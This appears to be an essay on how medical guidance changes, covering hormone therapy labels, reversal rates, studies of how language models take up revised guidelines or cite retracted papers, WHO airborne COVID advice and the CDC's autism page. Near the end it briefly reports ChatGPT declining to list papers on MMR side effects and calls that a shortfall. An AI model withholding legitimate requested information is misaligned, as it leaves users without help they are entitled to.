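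The argument about age is good, and so is the case for removing the boxed warning from vaginal creams. The argument about breast cancer is weaker. In the 2002 report, the confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.59, at the border of significance. In 2020, after about twenty years of follow-up, the investigators reported that the combined pill had raised breast cancer incidence by 28%, with an interval well above 1. Makary's narrower point holds up better, since the 2020 report found no significant increase in deaths from the disease. As for the formulation, the department also welcomed a generic version of Premarin in its announcement and called Premarin widely used. Premarin contains the same estrogen that the trial's participants took.

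Besides removing warnings, the department stated that women who start hormones within ten years of menopause may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. A 2015 Cochrane review found about half as much coronary disease among women who started that early, but the estimate ranged from 4% to 71% less, and the review also found more blood clots. When the FDA approved the first new labels in February 2026, its announcement repeated the claims about fractures and overall mortality but not the figures for heart disease and Alzheimer's.

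Critics also objected to the process. The FDA had held an expert panel in July 2025 and taken public comments, but it did not convene an advisory committee, the formal body of outside experts it often consults on contested decisions. It also didn't convene one when it revised the labels of three more patches in October 2026. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) cites a Guardian report that officials at the October briefing said they could provide the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that broad label changes could make harms less visible, especially to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers.

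Nine products no longer list cardiovascular disease and breast cancer in their boxed warnings, but warnings about both remain elsewhere in the prescribing information. The FDA has not said that these risks are zero, and it is still reviewing label changes that other companies have proposed.

By late 2026 doctors largely agreed on using hormones to treat menopausal symptoms. In October the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) updated its guidance for the first time since 2014. Robert Kauffman, who co-wrote it, told reporters that hormones are probably the best option for women with symptoms who are under 60 or within ten years of their last period, according to NPR's *Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia* (2026). The guidance advises against hormones for women with a history of blood clots, stroke, heart attack or certain cancers. JoAnn Manson of Harvard, lead author of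 a 2013 trial overview that rejected hormones for preventing chronic disease, told ABC News' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026) that they should be the first treatment for bothersome symptoms. Her two positions are consistent because one concerns preventing disease and the other concerns treating symptoms.

The use of hormones to prevent disease is still in dispute. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades preventive care, recommends against this use, giving it a D grade. It last did so in *Hormone Therapy in Postmenopausal Persons* (2022), after a review of 20 trials with 39,145 participants, according to ConsultantLive's *USPSTF reaffirms recommendations against hormone therapy for primary prevention in postmenopausal persons*. That advice is hard to reconcile with the health department's claims about heart disease and Alzheimer's.

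### One patient, four dates, three rules

Suppose a healthy woman of 52 with severe hot flashes asks a model whether she should take hormones, and whether they would also protect her heart. A developer could have the model repeat the current guideline, follow the strongest trial, or report the guideline along with its history and any disputes about it. Chatbots like today's did not exist for most of the period covered here, but we can ask what answer each rule would have produced.

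**In 2001**, a model that repeated the guideline would have encouraged her on both counts, and it would have been wrong about her heart. A model that followed the strongest trial would have used HERS, which found in 1998 that hormones did not prevent further heart attacks in 2,763 women with heart disease. Its answer would have been better but based on weak evidence, because those women were already ill and about 67 years old on average. If a model had given her the history, she would have learned that doctors recommended hormones for prevention, that the supporting studies could not rule out other explanations, that a trial in heart patients had found no benefit, and that a large trial in healthy women was under way. This was the most honest answer available, but it would have made her decision harder.

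By 2003, official advice had turned against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. A model repeating that advice would have corrected the mistaken claim that hormones would protect her heart, but it would also have passed on a warning based largely on women much older than her. A model that followed the strongest trial would have given her the same warning. If she had had a hysterectomy, she would have needed estrogen alone, and a model that applied the combined-hormone trial's result to her would also have told her to expect a higher risk of breast cancer. The trial of estrogen alone, which was still running in 2003, later pointed to a lower risk.

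Reporting the history would have helped less in 2003 than in 2001, because the dispute had barely begun. The pooled analysis by time since menopause came out four years later. The model could at least have told her that the trial's participants were on average eleven years older than she was and that most had no hot flashes, since the investigators knew both facts from the start.

By 2017 a model could not simply repeat the guideline on hormone therapy, because there were several. That year the US Preventive Services Task Force gave hormones a D, advising against their use to prevent chronic conditions, and its 2022 advice was the same (Healio, *USPSTF advises against hormone therapy to prevent chronic conditions after menopause*, 2022). *ACOG Releases Clinical Guidelines on Management of Menopausal Symptoms* (Hauk, 2014) summarises ACOG's guidance, which called hormones the best treatment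 for hot flashes, at the lowest dose and for the shortest time possible. The two did not conflict, because the task force's grade covers only women without symptoms. But a model that looked up "the guideline on hormone therapy" and found the D could easily have told a woman with hot flashes not to take hormones. The strongest trial was no help with her hot flashes, since most of its participants had none. A full history of the advice might have left her thinking that doctors disagreed about treating hot flashes, when for the most part they did not.

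In 2026 the task force and the health department disagree on whether hormones protect the heart, so a model that repeats official statements can match only one of them. The task force describes its recommendations as independent of the government. However, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department announced the label changes, appointed eight new members to the task force in September, nearly four months after dismissing its two vice chairs (Gleeson, 2026, *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*). The new panel might withdraw the D grade because it found a mistake in the earlier review, or for no good reason. A model that only repeats the current guideline would change its answer in either case.

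Following the strongest trial would protect the model from that, since the label changes came from a new reading of existing research, not from a new trial of similar size. But the rule would also base the model's answers on pills from the 1990s and ignore smaller, later studies of the treatments, such as patches, that many women now use.

Facts about the drug's label should also be overwritten separately from facts about its effects. By 30 October 2026, the correct answer to "Does my patch have a boxed warning about breast cancer?" had changed for some brands but not others. A company can update this answer from the FDA's current labels, preferably by retrieval because more changes are coming. There was much less reason to change the answer to "Will hormones protect my heart?" A developer that trained a model on the November 2025 announcement as a single new fact would probably have changed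 both answers.

Of the three rules, reporting the recommendation with its history works best across the four dates, provided the model starts with the recommendation that fits the person asking and mentions a dispute only if it could affect their decision. In 2026 this woman would hear that hormones are the leading treatment for her hot flashes unless she has a condition that rules them out, and that she shouldn't take them to protect her heart, because the evidence for that benefit is disputed. Someone still has to decide which disputes are serious enough to mention, since no rule about guidelines or trials can determine that.

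### How often established advice turns out to be wrong

If most guidelines had a history like this one, a model would have to hedge nearly all its medical advice. Researchers have tried to count medical reversals, cases where a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than an older treatment. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) covers ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

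Herrera-Perez and colleagues later examined 3,017 randomised trials in three journals and found 396 reversals, or 13% of the total. The share was 24% among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices; the other 1,373 tested new ones. They counted the Women's Health Initiative as a reversal of the use of hormones to prevent chronic disease. Someone who read only that hormone therapy had been reversed could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work for hot flashes either.

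Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) used the earlier figure to claim that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. The figure doesn't support that claim, because researchers don't randomly choose which practices to test. They have more reason to run an expensive trial when they already doubt a treatment, and hardly anyone would run one to test whether insulin lowers blood sugar. Editors may also prefer surprising results, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list.

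A little arithmetic shows how much is missing. Let $t$ be the share of practices that researchers test, $r$ the share of those that fail, and $u$ the share of untested practices that would fail if somebody tested them. The overall share of failing practices is

$$t\,r + (1-t)\,u$$

Suppose researchers test 100 of 1,000 practices and 40 fail. If 5% of the other 900 would also fail, the total is 85, or 8.5%. If half of them would fail, it is 490, or 49%. The reversal studies estimate $r$, the failure rate among tested practices, but not $u$, the rate among untested ones. In some fields $u$ could even be higher than $r$, since some practices go untested only because nobody has questioned them.

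The reversals in these counts aren't always final, either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of their 396 cases. Reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive on 28%, and the researchers found no review for the other 20%. The researchers also relied on each trial's authors to judge whether its result was negative.

Another way to measure reliability is to see how much of a guideline survives its next revision. Neuman and colleagues (2014) did this for 619 of the strongest recommendations on procedures and treatments from the two main American heart associations. In the next version, the associations kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%, according to *Preoperative management of antiplatelet drugs for a coronary artery stent*. This method avoids one problem with the reversal studies, because it counts recommendations whether or not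 they were tested in a trial. But it measures whether a committee repeated itself, not whether it was right. A committee may drop a recommendation because it is no longer needed, and it may keep a wrong one for years, as happened with preventive hormones before 2002.

For a developer, the most useful result is that recommendations based on weaker evidence were less likely to last. ACC's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) reports that the odds of a downgrade, reversal or omission were 3.14 times as high for recommendations based on opinion, and 3.49 times as high for those based on one trial or observational data, as for those based on multiple randomised trials. The 1990s advice to take hormones for prevention rested on observational data. A model given only the fact that this advice was official would have had no basis for treating it more cautiously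 than advice based on several good trials, so whoever loads guidelines into a medical model should include the grade of evidence for each recommendation.

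## How well models take up 1,709 revised clinical recommendations

Suppose a committee revises a guideline, as happened with hormone therapy, and a hospital wants its medical model to follow the new version. The hospital adds the new text to the model's input and asks for the updated recommendation. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in roughly this situation in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of cases, but only 77.9% of its answers included every important part of it.

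### Where the revisions came from

The researchers started with an existing collection of 3,411 guideline histories. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-5, to find pairs in which the later guideline directly revised the earlier one. Of the 1,266 pairs it found, 379 had usable full text for both versions. GPT-5 then listed the recommendations whose clinical content had changed, ignoring new wording and background discussion. In a separate pass, it checked that each guideline supported the recommendation attributed to it, that the two recommendations covered the same clinical question, and that the difference mattered to patients. The test, ChronoEvo, consists of the 1,709 candidates that passed, out of 1,849.

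Zeng and colleagues sorted the revisions into 12 kinds. Nearly a third (541) add a new recommendation. Others change how doctors diagnose a condition (177), carry out a procedure (164), set a dose or schedule (152) or monitor a patient (76). Some change the strength or certainty of the advice (149) or the threshold for acting on it (116), and some widen (104) or narrow (65) the group of patients it covers. The rest remove a recommendation (75), replace it with a different one (73), or fit no other category (17). The simplest example of an overwrite, replacing Francis with Leo, corresponds to only 4% of these revisions.

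The researchers tested one small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, under three conditions. In the *full-evidence* condition, it received the old recommendation, the relevant passages from the new guideline, the years of both, and an explicit request to update the advice. In the *prior-only* condition, it received the old recommendation and a request for current guidance, and in the *closed-book* condition, only the clinical topic. The results below come from the full-evidence condition, the only one in which the researchers tested the other 13 models. In this condition, a model does not have to find the right guideline or notice that it has changed.

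### Recognising a change and applying it

The study distinguishes three outcomes that a single accuracy score would combine. A response *recognises* a revision if it reflects the direction of the change. It is *clinically correct* if it is consistent with the new recommendation. It *fully incorporates* the revision only if it includes every clinically important part, such as the patient group, the dose and the strength of the advice. Suppose a guideline used to recommend drug A for a condition and now recommends drug B, except in people with kidney disease. A response that names drug B but omits the exception recognises the revision without fully incorporating it.

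| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

All 14 models recognised far more revisions than they fully incorporated. Larger models usually did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation hardly narrowed within any model family. Medical training didn't close it either, and the medical model MedGemma-27B did worse than Phi-4, a smaller general-purpose model.

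About 14% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct but incomplete, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for a concise recommendation. Such omissions are not always dangerous. It is more worrying that 8.4% of its answers were clinically wrong even though the model had the new evidence in its input.

Zeng and colleagues also broke down Qwen3-4B's results by kind of revision. The model did worst on replacements, recognising 94.5% of them but fully incorporating only 41.1%. It did best on removals, fully incorporating 72.0%. That order is plausible, since a removal only requires dropping the old advice, while a replacement also requires getting all of the new advice right. But there were only 73 replacements, and the differences across the 12 kinds fell just short of statistical significance. The low score for replacements was also not statistically significant after the researchers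 adjusted for recommendation length and other differences, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

The evidence on outdated advice is firmer. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers about changes in strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% for additions, and this difference remained after the same adjustments. When a committee downgrades a treatment from "recommended" to "may be considered", most of the sentence stays the same, and it is easy to keep too much of the old wording.

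The obvious remedy is to tell the model to put new evidence ahead of old advice. Anthropic does something similar when it ranks a medicine's label above Haiku 4.5's memory. With Qwen3-4B, such an instruction cut the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new advice went from 58.5% to 59.3%, a change small enough to be chance. The instruction helped the model discard old advice but not include the missing parts of the new advice.

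### Grading by another model

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so if it misread a guideline at the start, it could have graded every answer on that revision against the same wrong key. An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon checked the grading by assessing 300 responses without seeing GPT-5's grades. The researchers had chosen 50 of these responses to include more of certain kinds of revision, especially replacements.

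The surgeons judged that 92.3% of the responses recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the revision. GPT-5 was more lenient, judging that 57.3% of the same responses fully incorporated it. Of the 144 responses that the surgeons considered incomplete, 61 were also clinically wrong. GPT-5 matched the surgeons' final verdict on full incorporation for 85.3% of responses, close to the 88.0% on which the surgeons agreed with each other before discussing their differences.

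This makes the grading fairly credible, but the surgeons worked from the recommendations that GPT-5 had extracted, so their work is a weaker check on the answer key. Two surgeons also can't specialize in everything the guidelines cover. GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers and found nearly the same gap, but both graders come from OpenAI, as do the three highest-scoring models. The finding that every model leaves things out is therefore better supported than the size of OpenAI's lead.

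### What models answer from memory

A doctor may also ask a model about a treatment without giving it any document. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) studied how models answer such questions, using reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that pools evidence on medical questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions in their collection more than once and had changed its conclusion on 512 of them. Eight models had to classify each claim as supported, refuted or left undecided by current research.

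The models gave the outdated answer between 32.0% and 40.6% of the time. Random guessing among the three answers would produce the outdated one a third of the time, and the models' scores against the current answers were also close to chance. These figures are therefore better evidence that the models had little knowledge of these questions than that they retained old conclusions.

The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge. A Mistral model answered that probiotics can prevent a serious bowel disease in very premature babies, and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. Cochrane's 2023 update had found the evidence too weak and called for more large trials. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training text of another model, OLMo 2, and found more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones, because the older ones have had longer to spread across the web.

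Retrieval helped, but scores stayed low. When the researchers supplied the first abstract from a search of PubMed, a medical database, the scores of five models rose by 3 to 16 points out of 100, but none reached 43. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably know more. However, current models still learn from the web, where an old review can appear more often than its correction.

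### Updating a model by training

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to train new guidelines into a model's weights. They asked Qwen3-4B whether it accepted recommendations from current American cancer guidelines and collected the ones it rejected. They used these to build training questions that contrasted the model's own answer with the current one. They wrote the same updates in four formats: short answer, multiple choice with several right answers, fill in the blank, and matching, where several patient cases share one list of possible answers.

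The model then classified how far each cancer had advanced in 1,992 cases based on real patient records. Its accuracy rose from 57.6% before training to 64.8% with the matching questions and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the other formats. These cases tested whether the training carried over to related clinical work, which is harder than repeating each update, but even the best version got more than a third of them wrong. The training format also affected accuracy, and no guideline committee would have known about or approved that difference.

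The alternatives to training improved accuracy on the cancer cases but lowered the model's score on a general test of conversations with clinicians. One knowledge-editing method raised accuracy to 63.8%, but the general score fell from 0.247 to 0.099. Retrieval raised accuracy to about 60% and cut the general score to below 0.2. Earlier experiments had shown that single edits damage related facts, but here the damage extended well beyond those facts. Training with matching questions raised the general score slightly, to 0.263.

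An outdated test can also make a successful update look like a failure, which could lead a hospital to reject it. The researchers tested their models on MedGUIDE, an earlier set of questions based on 2024 guidelines. Only 43.8% of its questions on the most common type of lung cancer still agreed with current guidance. After training on matching questions, the model's score on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, but its score on lung cancer cases with a current answer key rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. For liver cancer, where 92.2% of the MedGUIDE questions still agreed with current guidance, the MedGUIDE score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%.

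### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Retractions ought to be the easiest kind of correction for a chatbot to follow. Unlike revising a guideline, checking whether a journal has retracted a paper takes no judgement, because the journal publishes a notice and a public database, Retraction Watch, lists the retraction.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper. When asked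 about a topic, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases.

The scoring was strict, since a reply that called a paper "heavily criticised" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The sample was small, and paid versions may have done better. But the problem persists. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal described in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017 and didn't mention the retraction.

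Without a web search, models do much worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 prominent retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted. The training text may explain part of this. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that one public collection of scientific papers for training models contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the collection doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools and used an AI model to do the reading, so the figures need independent confirmation.

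Gracia also tested a possible remedy, using errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws. Given the original and corrected passages side by side, five models had to pick the one that applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage had its date and a label showing which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. If papers carried retraction notices in the same way, models could probably flag retracted papers much better. However, choosing between two labelled passages is far easier than writing a complete recommendation, the task on which the models in ChronoEvo fell short.

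A label should also state the reason for a retraction. Journals retract papers for plagiarism and duplicate publication as well as for faulty results, so training a model to treat every retracted claim as false would introduce new errors.

### Whoever decides has to test

None of these failures arose because people disagreed about who had the right to make the correction. Guideline committees may revise their own recommendations and journals may retract their own papers, but neither can see how a particular hospital's model responds. The hospital or the company that supplies the model can, so whichever of them decides that the model should follow a new guideline should also have to show that it does.

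A few trial questions aren't enough to show whether the update worked. If 8.4% of a model's answers are clinically wrong, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, five independent test cases have a $0.916^5$, or about 64%, chance of revealing no error. It takes 35 cases to bring that chance below 5%. The cases should include patients who fall under the new exceptions, because a model can recognise a revision and still omit them. A clinician should check the answer key against the current guideline and grade at least some of the answers. The hospital should also repeat a broader test to check whether the update has damaged anything else. Until the model passes, the hospital can have it show doctors the guideline's own wording instead of composing a recommendation.

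## When health agencies and scientists disagree: airborne COVID-19, and vaccines and autism

Even the most respected official bodies can lack good reasons for their guidance, though a hospital that updates its model to match a new guideline usually assumes the reasons are good. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it took almost two years to describe the disease's spread as "airborne". In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, withdrew its support for a well-founded statement about vaccines and autism. A model made to repeat each agency's current position would have given users a wrong answer about COVID-19 and a misleading one about vaccines and autism.

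### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on social media. It explained that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which are too heavy to hang in the air. The practical advice depended on how the virus spread, because people can avoid falling droplets by keeping their distance and washing their hands, but if infectious particles float, people also need ventilation and better masks.

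The WHO published its reasoning the next day in a scientific brief on how the virus spreads. It used "airborne" only for particles smaller than 5 micrometres, which can stay in the air for long periods, and said that medical procedures such as inserting a breathing tube might produce them. For spread outside such procedures, the WHO relied largely on an analysis of 75,465 cases in China, which did not report airborne transmission. This was weak support for a statement labelled "FACT", because an analysis that wasn't designed to detect airborne spread could easily miss it.

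The 5-micrometre limit was also wrong. Particles many times that size can float long enough for someone across a room to inhale them. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced the error to tuberculosis research, in which 5 micrometres is roughly the size below which particles reach deep into the lungs. Later writers confused that limit with the size at which particles stop floating.

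Evidence against the WHO's position was already accumulating. On 10 March 2020, 61 people, including one with symptoms, attended a choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington. The CDC's investigation, published that May, found 52 further confirmed or probable cases and two deaths. The singers had shared snacks and stacked chairs together, so this outbreak alone couldn't prove that the virus was airborne, but droplets that fall within a metre or two don't easily explain so many infections.

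On 6 July, Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies airborne particles, and Donald Milton, an environmental health specialist, published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*. With the support of 239 scientists, they asked health authorities to recommend better ventilation, air filters and less crowding indoors. A group of hospital infection specialists replied in the same journal that COVID-19 spread much less readily than a classic airborne disease such as measles. Scientists therefore disagreed with one another, and some also disagreed with the WHO.

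The WHO changed its position in stages. On 9 July 2020 it accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. On 30 April 2021 it told the public that people could catch the virus by inhaling small particles, and in December 2021 it used the word "airborne". Soumya Swaminathan, its departing chief scientist, acknowledged in 2022 that the WHO should have used the word much earlier, based on the evidence available.

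### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's website stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. In the version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* posted that day, the agency argues that nobody can claim on the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, since researchers have yet to exclude the shots given to infants as a cause. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

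The CDC made the change at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, Koda reported for CNN. Former CDC leaders and current officials told reporters that the agency's career staff had no part in it, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. A former CDC official quoted by Kekatos (2025) in *CDC webpage says link between autism and vaccines has been ignored* said several experts used to vet such changes. After the revision, other pages on the CDC and FDA websites still reported no link between vaccines and autism, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). A chatbot that searched the CDC's website that week could have found official support for either answer.

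The CDC's case starts from the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. The agency argues that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" covers every vaccine, while the research does not. Its strongest support comes from reviews by another federal agency in 2014 and 2021 and by the Institute of Medicine in 2012, which found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTaP). The CDC describes this finding accurately, and researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately for a link to autism.

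But they have tested the specific ways vaccines were supposed to cause autism. Suspicion first fell on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine after a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield, which described 12 children and later proved fraudulent. It then moved to thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and to the aluminium salts that strengthen the immune response to several infant vaccines, including DTaP. Anders Hviid, a Danish epidemiologist, co-wrote three of the largest studies, which used national health records. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer diagnoses among children with more exposure.

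| Year | Children | Exposure | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 537,303 | MMR vaccine | Autistic disorder | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| 2019 | 657,461 | MMR vaccine | Autism | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
| 2025 | 1,224,176 | Each extra milligram of aluminium | Any neurodevelopmental disorder | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large one can rule out effects above a certain size. In the 2019 study, which Capital News Service's *CDC website now casts doubt on vaccines and their relationship to autism* (2025) also cites, the upper end of the confidence interval is a 2% increase in risk. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so an increase of that size would mean roughly two extra cases per 10,000 children, and the most likely value was no increase. The CDC objects that such studies neglect vulnerable subgroups, but Hviid and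 his coauthors examined several, including children whose siblings had autism, and found no increased risk there either.

The 2025 result doesn't show that aluminium protects children, because the families whose children received more of it probably differed in other ways. The CDC stresses this limitation of observational research, but researchers can't ethically run a trial that leaves children unprotected against measles.

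The agency is much less strict with evidence on the other side. It cites a 2014 study that compared the rise in autism with the rise in aluminium in the vaccine schedule, although many other things also rose over those years. It also singles out one result from the 2025 Danish study, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The journal's editor pointed out that the study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 27 significant results among 540 comparisons even if aluminium had no effect.

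The CDC also concedes that the official reviews found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism, so its objection to the old statement is strong only for some infant vaccines. It could have corrected the statement by writing that large studies have found no link for MMR or aluminium and that researchers have tested some vaccines less directly. Instead, the text it published leads parents to doubt all vaccines, including MMR, which has the best evidence of no link.

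Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US pediatricians, responded that more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link between vaccines and autism. After reviewing 31 studies, the WHO's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that there was no link.

### A heading and its footnote

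The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" on the revised page, followed by an asterisk, although the text below contradicted it. In a footnote that was still there in April 2026, the CDC said it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor who supports vaccines. Cassidy had voted to confirm Kennedy after Kennedy promised, among other things, not to take down such statements.

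By September 2026 the CDC had replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism and a promise of updates as reliable evidence appears. The page still included the claim that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based statement. Funk (2026) reported on 24 July, in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, that Senator Cassidy had announced support for the president's nominee to lead the CDC after changes to the page. The administration needed Cassidy's vote, and he was able to get the footnote changed but not the main claim.

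New evidence did not prompt the original revision, and none had appeared by the following summer. That August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's closed-door research had not yet found evidence linking vaccines to autism.

### Two schedules for the same child

The disagreement also extended to the childhood vaccine schedule, which lists the shots children should routinely get and at what ages. The AAP's schedule had long matched the CDC's. The AAP broke with the agency in August 2025 by recommending COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months. In January 2026, a CDC memo cut the number of routine childhood recommendations from 17 to 11, according to the website History of Vaccines. The CDC stopped recommending vaccines against flu, rotavirus, and hepatitis A and B, among others, for every child, while the AAP kept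 recommending them.

The AAP and other medical groups had already sued Kennedy in July 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, they allege that the health agencies skipped required procedures and acted arbitrarily when they downgraded vaccines and replaced the members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy* reported that in the first half of 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that both actions probably broke the law on how agencies make decisions. He restored the earlier schedule by blocking the January memo, and he suspended 13 of the committee's 15 new members, noting that only about six of the 15 had meaningful relevant experience.

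The government appealed, and Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". In August, President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. In September, a federal judge in California allowed a group of states to pursue a separate challenge to the cuts, as Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reported.

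Murphy's order was still in force when the appeal court heard the case on 6 October. The government's lawyer told the judges that the committee could not meet because the courts might block any new appointments too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The judges had doubts about the order, and one judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). If the government wins on that point, Kennedy could appoint a new committee without any change in the evidence about vaccines.

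The courts can check whether the government followed the proper procedure, but that doesn't settle a scientific question. The claims that Georgetown Law lists do not cover the autism page. Some pediatricians have stopped waiting for the outcome and are writing their own guidance for families. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that John Snyder, a pediatrician in Massachusetts, used the CDC as a main source for 30 years and now calls it "completely unreputable".

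This makes even "What does the government recommend?" hard for a model to answer. As of October 2026, a court had restored one federal schedule while the president was recommending a shorter one. A model can report both, with their dates and legal status, and add that the AAP publishes its own schedule. A developer that trained the January memo into a model's weights would have had to undo the change within months.

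### What ChatGPT tells parents

The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE) informally tested ChatGPT on some of these questions. Ross (2026) reported the results in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* on 14 October, by which time Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year. ChatGPT strongly recommended the measles vaccine and answered that the best available evidence shows it does not cause autism. It cited the CDC for the timing of the two doses.

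ChatGPT used the agency as a source for the dose schedule but did not adopt its doubts about vaccines and autism. That is sensible, because the agency is still right about most things. We can't tell from the answers whether OpenAI arranged this, whether the model learned it from decades of research in its training text, or whether a web search happened to find good pages.

The testers also pushed ChatGPT to help them refuse the vaccine. When they asked for papers on the health risks of MMR, it replied that it would separate papers on real side effects from those that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it listed no papers. MMR does have rare side effects, including seizures caused by fever, so a parent who asks for the research on them should get it, even if the model has answered accurately about autism. Ross described one informal test of a single chatbot,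 so the results give little indication of how other chatbots would respond, or how ChatGPT would respond to a differently worded question.

### Platforms that enforced official advice

Social media companies tried to make official bodies the standard for acceptable posts. In April 2020 Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube, told CNN that anything against WHO recommendations would violate the site's policy. YouTube's written rules banned medical misinformation about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. Taken literally, Wojcicki's standard could have prohibited a video by an aerosol scientist explaining that the virus was airborne. A few weeks earlier, the WHO had posted as fact that it was not.

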